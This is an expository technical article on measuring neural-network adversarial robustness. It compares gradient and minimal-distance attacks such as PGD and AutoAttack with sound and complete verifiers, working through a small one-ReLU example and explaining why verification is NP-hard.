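# Attacks as a substitute for verifiers in measuring the adversarial robustness of neural networks

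## What is being measured, and how attacks and verifiers err

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so little that a person would hardly notice, but which the network gets wrong.

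Researchers measure robustness with two kinds of program. An attack searches for a harmful change to an input. It takes little compute but may miss a change that exists. A verifier tries to prove that no harmful change exists, which takes far more compute and often ends without an answer. Public rankings mostly rest on attacks. RobustBench, a widely used leaderboard of robust models, relies on AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*). Whether a robustness figure from attacks can stand in for a proof depends on what both tools estimate and in which direction each errs.

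### Margin and budget

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and computes a score f_j(x) for every class j. Its answer is the class with the highest score. If y is the right class, the margin is the score of y minus the best of the other scores:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), over all j ≠ y

A positive margin means the network's answer is correct. An adversary replaces x with x + δ to try to reduce the margin to zero or below. A margin of zero is a tie, which counts as an error.

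The change δ needs a limit, because a large enough change can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, and the network would then be right to answer 8. This limit is the perturbation budget ε, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so an L2 budget allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. For an input of two pixels, the permitted region is a square under L∞ and a circle under L2. The altered input must also be valid, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, they must stay in that range. An adversarial example is a valid input within ε of x that the network gets wrong although it got x right.

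The customary perturbation budgets are conventions. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images whose channels take 256 values. They knew of no published reasons for these numbers. A budget of 8/255 is about 3% of a pixel's full range. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people in trials were bad at spotting weak perturbations but much better at spotting strong ones, and suggests that changes of 8/255 are too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks.

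### The adversarial distance

The budget is a choice made by the person running the test. The adversarial distance, d*(x), belongs to the network and the input: it is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer on x. A toy case shows how it relates to the margin. Take the two-pixel input x = (0.5, 0.3) and suppose that the margin is the linear function

m(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.4

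which equals 0.7 at this input. Lowering the first pixel by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 removes 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and no smaller L∞ change will do, so d* is 0.1 in that norm. In the L2 norm the cheapest route moves the pixels in proportion to their weights, by −0.084 and +0.112, and d* is 0.14. In general the distance for a linear margin is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights (here 7) for L∞, or by their Euclidean length (here 5) for L2, as long as the result stays in the valid range.

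Real networks have no such formula, because their margin is a nonlinear function of the input. Most verification work concerns ReLU networks, which consist of additions, multiplications by constants and the function max(0, z). *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm settles every case in polynomial time. This is why the two kinds of approximation are used.

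Papers use several names for d*. Marro and Lombardi call it the "decision boundary distance", and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) call it the "minimum adversarial distortion" in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues use "critical ε" for the largest perturbation size to which the network is provably robust on a given input, which in theory differs from d* only by an arbitrarily small amount.

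True robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which d*(x) > ε. This single figure discards much of the information in the distribution of distances. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) describe the extreme case in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, where a model that withstands changes just short of ε on every input scores 0%, the same as a model with no robustness at all. Bosman and colleagues note that the inputs that pass may also differ, tolerating barely more than ε or several times as much.

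Risse and colleagues attacked two models on CIFAR-10. The first came from certified training, which optimises a bound that a verifier can prove. The second came from adversarial training, which uses inputs produced by an attack, combined with a term that rewards large margins. Under attack at ε = 1/255, the models' accuracies were 57% and 58% respectively, but at 8/255 they were 27% and 16%. Testing only at 1/255 would have made the two models look equally robust. Plotting robust accuracy against ε avoids this problem, and amounts to plotting the share of inputs whose d* exceeds each value of ε.

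### Two inequalities

Both tools are after the same quantity. Let M(x, ε) be the smallest margin anywhere in the permitted region around x. The input is robust exactly when M is positive. An attack evaluates the margin at particular points of the region, and the lowest value it meets cannot lie below the minimum. A typical fast verifier minimises over a larger, simpler set that contains everything the network can produce and some things it cannot, so its result B(x, ε) cannot lie above the minimum:

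B(x, ε) ≤ M(x, ε) ≤ m(x + δ), for every permitted δ

If the attack finds a value of zero or below, M is also zero or below, and the network is certainly not robust at this input. If the attack stops at a positive value, M may still be negative. If B is positive, M is positive too, and the network is robust at this input. If B is negative, the cause may be a real weakness in the network or the extra points in the enlarged set.

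The same reasoning carries over to distances. An adversarial example at distance a(x) is one of the changes among which d* is the smallest, so d* cannot exceed a(x). A proof that no change of size r(x) or less alters the answer puts d* beyond r(x). Therefore:

certified radius r(x) ≤ d*(x) ≤ distance a(x) found by an attack

Now fix the budget and count inputs. Every correctly classified input with a valid certificate is robust, and every robust input survives every attack. The certified inputs are thus a subset of the robust ones, which are a subset of the survivors. Dividing by the number of test inputs gives:

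certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

These relations hold only if the verifier never returns a wrong result and each adversarial example lies within the budget and the valid range. The attack and the verifier must also use the same network, inputs and norm.

All three accuracies are available for one MNIST digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested with an L∞ budget of 0.1. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,589 survived projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the network's gradient in small steps. An exact calculation found that 9,562 were robust. An earlier verifier that needs less computation had certified 9,418. Without the exact calculation, 171 images would have been undecided, because the attack had not broken them and the earlier verifier had not certified them. Of these, 27 had adversarial examples and 144 had none. *Compositional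 Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the share of such undecided inputs the certification gap.

Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network once, so a successful attack settles a case with little computation. A failed attack settles nothing, because the absence of adversarial examples is a claim about every point in the region. Marro and Lombardi classify proving this absence as coNP-complete, and complexity theorists generally expect that such problems do not always have short proofs.

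### Sound, complete, exact, relaxed

A verifier is sound if it certifies only inputs that are robust. If someone has proved that the margin m(x) never falls by more than K per unit of distance, then no change smaller than m(x)/K can bring it to zero, and a program that certifies inputs up to that radius is sound. The program is not sound if K is only an estimate. A popular score called CLEVER estimates K by sampling gradients near the input, and Siedel and colleagues warn that the result looks like a certified radius but carries no guarantee.

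Conversely, a complete verifier certifies every robust input, given enough time. A program that runs an attack and declares the input robust whenever the attack finds nothing is trivially complete, because a robust input has no adversarial example to find. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) classifies heuristic searches as complete but not sound, so using an attack in place of a verifier means giving up soundness.

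An exact verifier has both properties, given unlimited time. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, for example, translates the network's arithmetic into a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that could be either on or off, and returns either an adversarial example or a certificate. Under a time limit it leaves some inputs unresolved, as an incomplete verifier does.

A relaxed verifier is sound but incomplete. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the kind that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. The intervals don't capture how units vary together, so they include combinations of values that no input produces, and the verifier fails to certify some robust inputs.

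Some certificates are probabilistic. Randomised smoothing, which certifies a version of the classifier that averages over random noise, has a small chance of giving a wrong certificate. Li, Xie and Li (2020) give 99.9% as an example confidence level in *SoK*.

Readers who move between papers should check the vocabulary each time:

- Li and colleagues count a certificate for a non-robust input as a false positive. For Meng and colleagues a false positive is a false alarm about a network that is in fact safe. A sound verifier rules out the former and permits the latter.
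- Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reserve "unsound" for methods that can only disprove properties, which is to say attacks.
- Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, ask more of a complete verifier than most authors do: it must also never answer "unknown".
- Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give the name "empirical robust accuracy" to certified accuracy, where many readers would take "empirical" to mean a result from an attack. They also reverse the sign of the margin, so that negative means safe.

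### When a failed attack is good enough

Bunel and colleagues open their case for verification with Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". As logic this is unanswerable. People still have to act on networks that no verifier can handle, and for them the useful quantity is the share of surviving inputs that have an adversarial example after all. If b is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example, q the fraction of those that the attack misses, and g the share that is robust, then that quantity is

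bq / (bq + g)

In the MNIST example, PGD missed 27 of the 249 vulnerable images, so q was about 11%, which is high for a detector. Yet only 0.3% of the survivors were vulnerable, because nearly all the images were robust. On a network of the same architecture tested at a budget of 0.4, the results of Tjeng and colleagues imply that PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable images and that 16% of the survivors were vulnerable. Surviving PGD was therefore much weaker evidence of robustness on this network than on the first.

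Using such a percentage also means assuming that inputs arrive at random. It suits a developer who wants an average over a test set, but is much less suitable for a security engineer, because an attacker will look for the inputs that the standard attack missed and may have more time or a better method.

The distance a(x) at which an attack succeeds is more informative than the attack's failure at a single budget ε. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when d* was close to ε, so an input that survives well beyond the budget gives better grounds for confidence than one tested only at the budget. Suppose that, for networks of a certain kind, an attack never overestimates d* by more than a fraction k. Then d* is at least a(x)/(1 + k), and the input is robust whenever a(x) exceeds (1 + k)ε. With k = 5% and a budget of 0.1, a(x) would have to exceed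 0.105. Marro and Lombardi make a case for using attacks in certification along these lines, with average overestimates of 2 to 5% on small networks. However, the argument needs a bound that holds for every input, and the overestimate for a single input may be far above the average.

Relying on a failed attack is therefore reasonable when someone has measured the attack's misses on comparable networks, the input survives by a wide margin, and an occasional miss would be tolerable. Measuring the misses is difficult because it requires exact distances, which are available mainly for small networks, whereas people have to rely on attacks for large ones. On large networks, as Scionis and colleagues observe of AutoAttack, a high score may result from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

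## How a gradient attack and a verifier work on one small network

Anyone can work through a network with one input and one ReLU by hand, and such a network is already complicated enough to defeat a standard attack. Take the margin

m(x) = 1 − 0.5x − 3·ReLU(−x − 0.4)

and the test input x = 0, where the margin is 1 and the network's answer is correct. The budget is 1, so the adversary may choose any value from −1 to 1. Valid inputs run from −3 to 3, which leaves room to try larger budgets.

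The ReLU outputs zero when x is −0.4 or more and is active below that, so the margin consists of two straight pieces:

m(x) = 1 − 0.5x for x ≥ −0.4

m(x) = 2.2 + 2.5x for x < −0.4

To the right of the test input, the margin falls slowly, to 0.5 at x = 1 and zero at x = 2. To the left, it first rises to 1.2 at x = −0.4, then falls five times as steeply as on the right, crossing zero at x = −0.88 and reaching −0.3 at x = −1. The nearest adversarial example is therefore on the left, even though the margin first rises in that direction. The adversarial distance d* is 0.88, so the network is not robust at a budget of 1.

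### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. It repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

L is a loss that grows as the network's answer gets worse, usually the cross-entropy loss used in training, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input. Because the update uses only the gradient's sign, every pixel moves up or down by the full step size α. Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to its permitted range. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which rises whenever the margin m falls, so on the worked network PGD takes steps to reduce m.

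With α = 0.1, the attack starts at x = 0, where the slope of the margin is −0.5, so it moves right. After ten steps it is at x = 1. The eleventh step would take it to 1.1, but the projection puts it back at 1. The margin there is 0.5, so the attack ends without finding an adversarial example.

Neither more steps nor longer ones would help. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step as long as the whole budget, also lands on x = 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations and warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of iterations. Starting from x = 0, the attack first succeeds when the budget is raised to 2. Taking 2 as the adversarial distance would overestimate it by a factor of 2.3.

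The common remedy is to start from a random point in the permitted region and repeat the attack several times. Any start below −0.4 is on the steep piece, where downhill is to the left, so the attack reaches an adversarial example. That stretch covers 0.6 of the region's width of 2, so a uniform random start succeeds with probability 0.3. Ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, and twenty with probability 0.08%. Without gradient steps, a random guess would succeed only 6% of the time, because only the inputs from −1 to −0.88 are adversarial.

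On a real network, nobody knows what share of starting points lead to an adversarial example, and it can be tiny. If an attack changed ten pixels and each had to start in the right 30% of its range, a uniformly random start would succeed about six times in a million.

Mądry and colleagues looked for such hidden weak spots by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss than PGD, but conceded that isolated ones could exist.

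Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of an attack missing an adversarial image in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a small convolutional network's classification of a handwritten 8, using 200 PGD steps and ten restarts at a budget of 0.1, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an 8. An exhaustive search found a change within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a 2. They chose this image to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often attacks miss.

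### Attacks that seek the smallest change

PGD tests one budget at a time, so each new budget needs a new run. Other attacks estimate d* directly. Siedel and colleagues propose the simplest method, which is to take small PGD steps and stop as soon as the network's prediction changes. On the worked network, starting from x = 0, this method gives a distance of 2.

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) moves faster. At each iteration it replaces the network with its tangent at the current point, then changes the input by the smallest amount that would bring the tangent to zero. It repeats this until the network's answer flips, then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. At x = 0 the tangent is 1 − 0.5x, which is zero at x = 2, so DeepFool returns 2.04 after one iteration. The paper describes the method as greedy and does not claim that it finds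 the smallest change.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), combines the size of the change and the margin in a single quantity and minimises it by gradient descent:

‖δ‖ + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the answer relative to staying close to the original input. If c is too small, the attack stays close and never changes the answer. If it is too large, the attack follows whichever route to the boundary looks steepest and ends up farther away than necessary. The paper's procedure therefore looks for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. On the worked network, the attack stays at x = 0 when c is below 2 and moves right to x = 2 when c is above 2. It never reaches x = −0.88, where the combined quantity is lower, because moving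 left from 0 at first makes both terms worse.

In that paper, the choice of loss made a threefold difference to the distances found, and cross-entropy, which earlier work had favoured, did worst of the seven candidates. The paper also reports that, 70% of the time, the smallest workable c gives a result within 5% of the best over all values of c. That best result may itself be far above d*.

The Brendel-Bethge attack, introduced in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), starts at an input that the network already assigns to another class, such as the nearest image in the dataset with a different answer. It runs up to ten steps of binary search between this input and the clean one to find a point on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. Then it follows the boundary towards the clean input. Each step solves a small optimisation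 problem to get as close to the clean input as possible while staying on the local tangent of the boundary, inside the valid input range and within a set distance of the current point.

The small network's boundary consists of two separate points, −0.88 and 2, so the attack's result depends on where it starts. It finds −0.88 from x = −2 and 2 from x = 3. With more inputs, the boundary is usually a connected surface along which the attack can travel, although it may still stop at a point that is only the nearest locally. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, Brendel and colleagues obtained a median L2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Both figures are upper bounds on the true median, so the Carlini-Wagner figure was at least 2.8 times too large.

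The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, improves on DeepFool's main weakness, which is that nothing draws it back towards the original input. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Replace the boundary with its tangent approximation at the current point.
2. Find the point on this approximate boundary that is nearest to the current point, and the one that is nearest to the original input.
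3. Move to a weighted average of the two, going slightly too far so as to cross the real boundary.
4. If the answer has changed, record the distance and go back a tenth of the way towards the original input before continuing.

After the last iteration, FAB briefly searches the line between the best adversarial example and the original input for a closer adversarial example. Because FAB returns a distance for every input, one run gives the attacked accuracy at every budget.

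FAB's first run on the worked network also ends near 2, but its random restarts are more useful. Each restart begins at half the best distance found so far or half the budget, whichever is smaller, which here means at −0.5 or 0.5. From −0.5, the tangent is 2.2 + 2.5x, and the next step lands almost exactly at −0.88. Each restart therefore has an even chance of finding the true distance.

### What AutoAttack contains

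Each of these attacks depends on a starting point, a step rule and a loss, and a poor choice of any of them can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the person running the test would not have to make those choices. Its four attacks are:

| Component | Method | Effort per input |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size, on the cross-entropy loss | 100 steps, no random restarts |
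| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same, on a rescaled margin, aiming at one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | Search for the smallest change towards one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

APGD (Auto-PGD) begins with a step of twice the budget, so it can cross the whole region at once, and adds some momentum from the previous step. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. It therefore explores widely at first and refines later. APGD still fails on the worked network when it starts from x = 0, because its first step takes it to x = 1, where it stays.

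The rescaled margin, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with the sign reversed to make it a loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes neither its answers nor the DLR, but it can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which is a simple case of gradient masking. The targeted version of the DLR also uses the fourth-highest score, so the standard AutoAttack needs at least four classes.

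An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it, and combining the attacks in this way matters more than the strength of the best one. One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's evaluation had an accuracy of 79.28% on unaltered images. FAB did not reduce this at all, so a test with FAB alone would have made the defence look perfect. APGD reduced the accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and to 32.34% with the ratio, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, because even Square Attack missed some images that a gradient attack could break.

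Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Running four different searches reduces the chance that all of them miss the same adversarial example, but the procedure does not limit what all four can miss.

### Bounding the margin from below

Interval bound propagation, the simplest way to bound the margin over the whole permitted region, works through the network one operation at a time. For a budget ε between 0.4 and 3, the worked network gives:

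x lies between −ε and ε

z = −x − 0.4 lies between −ε − 0.4 and ε − 0.4

h = ReLU(z) lies between 0 and ε − 0.4

m = 1 − 0.5x − 3h is at least 1 − 0.5ε − 3(ε − 0.4) = 2.2 − 3.5ε

This bound is positive as long as ε is below 2.2/3.5, so the certified radius is about 0.63. For a full layer with weight matrix W and constants b, Gowal and colleagues store each range as a centre μ and a half-width r. The layer turns the centre into Wμ + b and the half-width into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

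The method falls short of 0.88 because it adds two worst cases that occur at different inputs. The term −0.5x is lowest at x = ε, while h is highest at x = −ε. At a budget of 1, the method gives −1.3 for the lowest margin in the region, but the true value is −0.3.

A better bound keeps the connection between a ReLU's input and its output. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

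h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against z, these three inequalities enclose a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU itself, and its upper side is the straight line joining the ReLU's endpoints. Ehlers proposed this relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). Since all the constraints are linear, linear programming can find the lowest margin that satisfies them.

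At a budget of 1, z lies between −1.4 and 0.6, and the upper side of the triangle is h ≤ 0.3(z + 1.4), which equals 0.3(1 − x). Substituting this into the margin gives

m ≥ 1 − 0.5x − 0.9(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.4x

The lowest value in the region, at x = −1, is −0.3, which equals the true minimum. For any budget ε above 0.4, the bound at x = −ε is 2.2 − 2.5ε, which is positive for ε below 0.88. The triangle relaxation therefore certifies robustness up to the full adversarial distance.

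The triangle relaxation is exact here because the network has a single ReLU with a single input. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set of points as over the smallest convex shape around them. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) stress in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the triangle is optimal only for each ReLU taken separately, not for the network as a whole.

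A relaxed verifier can give different certificates to two networks that agree on every input, because its result depends on how each network computes its function. We can show this by adding two units to the example network, both computing ReLU(x), one with a weight of +1 and the other with a weight of −1. They cancel, so the margin is unchanged for every input and d* is still 0.88. The relaxation, however, treats the two units separately. At x = 0 it allows the first to be 0 while the second is ε/2, which lowers the bound there to 1.6 − 2ε. The certified radius drops from 0.88 to 0.80, or from 0.63 to 0.49 with interval bounds.

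Solving a linear program for every bound is slow on large networks, so many verifiers simplify the triangle. They keep the upper side but replace the two lower sides with one line, h ≥ a·z, with a slope a between 0 and 1. The verifier can then substitute these lines backward through the network, layer by layer, until the bound on the margin depends only on the input. For the network with the cancelling pair, a slope of 0 gives a radius of 0.67, a slope of 0.25 gives 0.80, which matches the full triangle, and a slope of 0.5, parallel to the upper side, gives 0.73. Salman and colleagues place Fast-Lin and DeepZ among the verifiers that use parallel lines, while CROWN and DeepPoly can use other slopes. A later version of CROWN, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent.

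### Splitting into cases

The alternative to a better relaxation is to divide the problem until there is nothing left to relax. The ReLU in the original network is either active or inactive, and in each case the margin is linear:

- Inactive: x is between −0.4 and 1, and the margin is 1 − 0.5x. The minimum is 0.5, at x = 1.
- Active: x is between −1 and −0.4, and the margin is 2.2 + 2.5x. The minimum is −0.3, at x = −1.

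The lower of the two is the exact answer. The same comparison gives the distance d*. The margin reaches zero at a distance of 2 in the inactive case and 0.88 in the active case, so d* is 0.88. PGD from x = 0 had in effect examined only the inactive case.

A network with n ReLUs that could each be active or inactive has up to 2ⁿ combinations, too many to list when n is in the hundreds. Branch and bound avoids examining most of them. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region, using one of the relaxations above. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits the region or a ReLU into two parts and bounds each part separately. It discards every part with a positive bound, because no adversarial example can be there, and keeps splitting the rest. Bounds improve as the parts shrink, because fewer ReLUs can change state within a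 small part. Bunel and colleagues show that many complete verifiers, including some built on logic solvers, are instances of branch and bound.

Even interval bounds are good enough if the verifier keeps splitting the range of inputs. The table shows such a search on the worked network at a budget of 1. The search halves a range of inputs at each stage and runs the network once at the midpoint of each range it keeps.

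| Range of x | Lower bound on the margin | Margin at the midpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1.30 | 1.00 | split |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | not needed | discard |
| −1 to 0 | −0.80 | 0.95 | split |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.70 | not needed | discard |
| −1 to −0.5 | −0.55 | 0.33 | split |
| −0.75 to −0.5 | 0.20 | not needed | discard |
| −1 to −0.75 | −0.43 | 0.01 | split |
| −1 to −0.875 | −0.36 | −0.14 | adversarial example |

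After four splits, the verifier reaches x = −0.9375, which the network misclassifies. By then it has proved that there is no adversarial example between −0.75 and 1. The first part it discarded was the right-hand side, where PGD got stuck.

Splitting the ReLU would have taken one split instead of four. The difference is much greater for images, because halving the range of one pixel out of thousands hardly changes the bounds. Bunel and colleagues found that methods that split the input did well on problems with few inputs but were slow or ineffective on high-dimensional ones, and they developed a rule for choosing which ReLU to split instead. In the network with the cancelling pair, splitting one of the two added units fixes the sign of x, which also settles the other. The two terms then cancel exactly, and the certified radius returns to 0.88.

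The mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues makes the same case distinction through constraints that general-purpose optimisation software accepts. For each undecided ReLU, with a binary variable a that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not, the constraints are:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

At a budget of 1, the last two constraints become h ≤ 0.6a and h ≤ z + 1.4(1 − a). If a = 0, h must be 0, and if a = 1, h must equal z, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. The solver minimises the margin over x, h and a together, and finds a minimum of −0.3 at x = −1 with a = 1. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again, as Tjeng and colleagues point out. A solver typically starts from that relaxation and then branches on the binary variables.

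The number of binary variables depends on the budget. At a budget of 0.3, z lies between −0.7 and −0.1, so the ReLU is always inactive and needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs largely because most units were stable, meaning that the sign of z could not change within the region. Their verifier first computes interval bounds for each unit. It computes slower, tighter bounds only if the sign of z is still uncertain, because they would not simplify a unit whose sign is already known. The verifier also drops any class whose score cannot be the highest anywhere in the region.

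### From yes-or-no answers to a distance

A mixed-integer program can look for d* directly by minimising the size of the change, on condition that the network's answer is wrong. Most verifiers only answer a yes-or-no question about one budget, but repeated questions also lead to a distance, because a network that is robust at one budget is robust at every smaller one. Binary search uses this to halve the remaining range with each query. On the worked network an exact verifier gives:

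| Budget | Answer | d* lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | adversarial example | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | robust | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | robust | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.875 | robust | 0.875 and 1 |
| 0.9375 | adversarial example | 0.875 and 0.9375 |
| 0.90625 | adversarial example | 0.875 and 0.90625 |

Six queries narrow d* to a range about 0.03 wide, and ten would narrow it to 0.002. The search can go faster if the verifier returns the adversarial example it finds. The branch-and-bound search above found one at −0.9375 when the budget was 1, which would have lowered the upper limit to 0.9375 after the first query. With a relaxed verifier, the same procedure converges on that verifier's certified radius, which is 0.63 for interval bounds, and the upper limit on d* has to come from an attack.

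In practice, verifiers sometimes run out of time or memory before answering a query, which leaves no basis for choosing which half of the search range to keep. Bosman and colleagues deal with this by running several queries in parallel. If the program proves the network robust at one budget, it stops the queries at smaller budgets because the proof covers them too. If it finds an adversarial example, it stops the queries at larger budgets, where the same example is still valid.

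Bosman and colleagues searched a grid of 200 budgets on 12 MNIST networks. In theory, a search that runs one query at a time needs at most eight queries on this grid if no more than one goes unanswered. In practice it took 12.7 on average, and running two at a time took 11.8. Unanswered queries also widened the final range in 61 of 2,301 network-image pairs. In those cases the paper reports the largest budget at which the network was proved robust, which is a lower bound on d* but may be well below it.

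### The attack inside the verifier

To show that an input is not robust, an exact verifier has to find an adversarial example. The midpoint column of the branch-and-bound table records its attempts to find one by running the network at the midpoint of each part. This is a very weak attack, and a verifier can use PGD instead. Any point with a margin of zero or below ends the search, even if many parts are still open. The verifier can also use the relaxation to choose points to try. At a budget of 1, the triangle bound on the worked network was lowest at x = −1, and running the network on that input confirms that it is adversarial.

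It therefore makes sense to attack first and attempt a proof only if the attack fails. NNV, a tool described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), works in this order. It runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs. If none is a counterexample, it computes a coarse relaxation, then a finer one, and finally runs an exact analysis where feasible. On the worked network at a budget of 1, a hundred uniform samples would all miss the adversarial stretch only 0.2% of the time. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks.

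The proof stage is useful on inputs that survive the attack. On the worked network, PGD from x = 0 fails at budgets of 0.8 and 1, with final margins of 0.6 and 0.5, although the network is robust at 0.8 and vulnerable at 1. These two attack results alone are not enough to tell the cases apart. The triangle bound is 0.2 at the smaller budget, which proves robustness, and −0.3 at the larger one, which is inconclusive.

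The competition's scoring reflects the same asymmetry between finding a violation and proving that none exists. A tool earns ten points for a correct answer of either kind and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it. The organisers then run the network on that input and check whether the output violates the property.

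## What a verifier costs and how far its answer can be trusted

The time a gradient attack takes is easy to predict. It equals the number of steps, times the number of restarts, times the time for one forward and one backward pass through the network. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so attacking one image with 100 steps and 10 restarts takes roughly as much computation as classifying 3,000 images. On a network twice the size, the attack takes roughly twice as long.

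There is no such formula for a verifier's running time. As the previous section explained, k undecided ReLUs give up to 2ᵏ cases. Twenty give up to about a million, and fifty give up to about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years to check at a million cases per second. Branch and bound can skip most of the cases on some queries but not on others, so the same verifier may need seconds on one query and days on another.

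### Why the worst case is so bad

A better verifier is unlikely to make every query fast, because verifying a network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each requiring at least one of its three statements to be true. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

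A small construction turns such a puzzle into a network. The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and its margin is a sum of penalties. The clause above contributes

ReLU(c − a − b)

which is 1 if an assignment violates the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. Each variable also contributes a penalty for values between 0 and 1:

a − ReLU(2a − 1)

This term is 0 when a is 0 or 1, and positive in between. If the test input sets every variable to 0.5 and the L∞ budget is 0.5, the margin is positive at the test input and reaches zero within the budget only at an assignment that satisfies every clause. An adversarial example for this network is therefore a solution to the puzzle, and proving robustness means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

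Marro and Lombardi prove by reduction from 3-SAT that finding an adversarial example for a ReLU network is NP-complete and that proving there is none is coNP-complete. They build on Katz and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that proving linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Both classifications still hold, because NP-completeness does not depend on that conjecture. Both tasks are therefore hard, and an attack is fast only because it may fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

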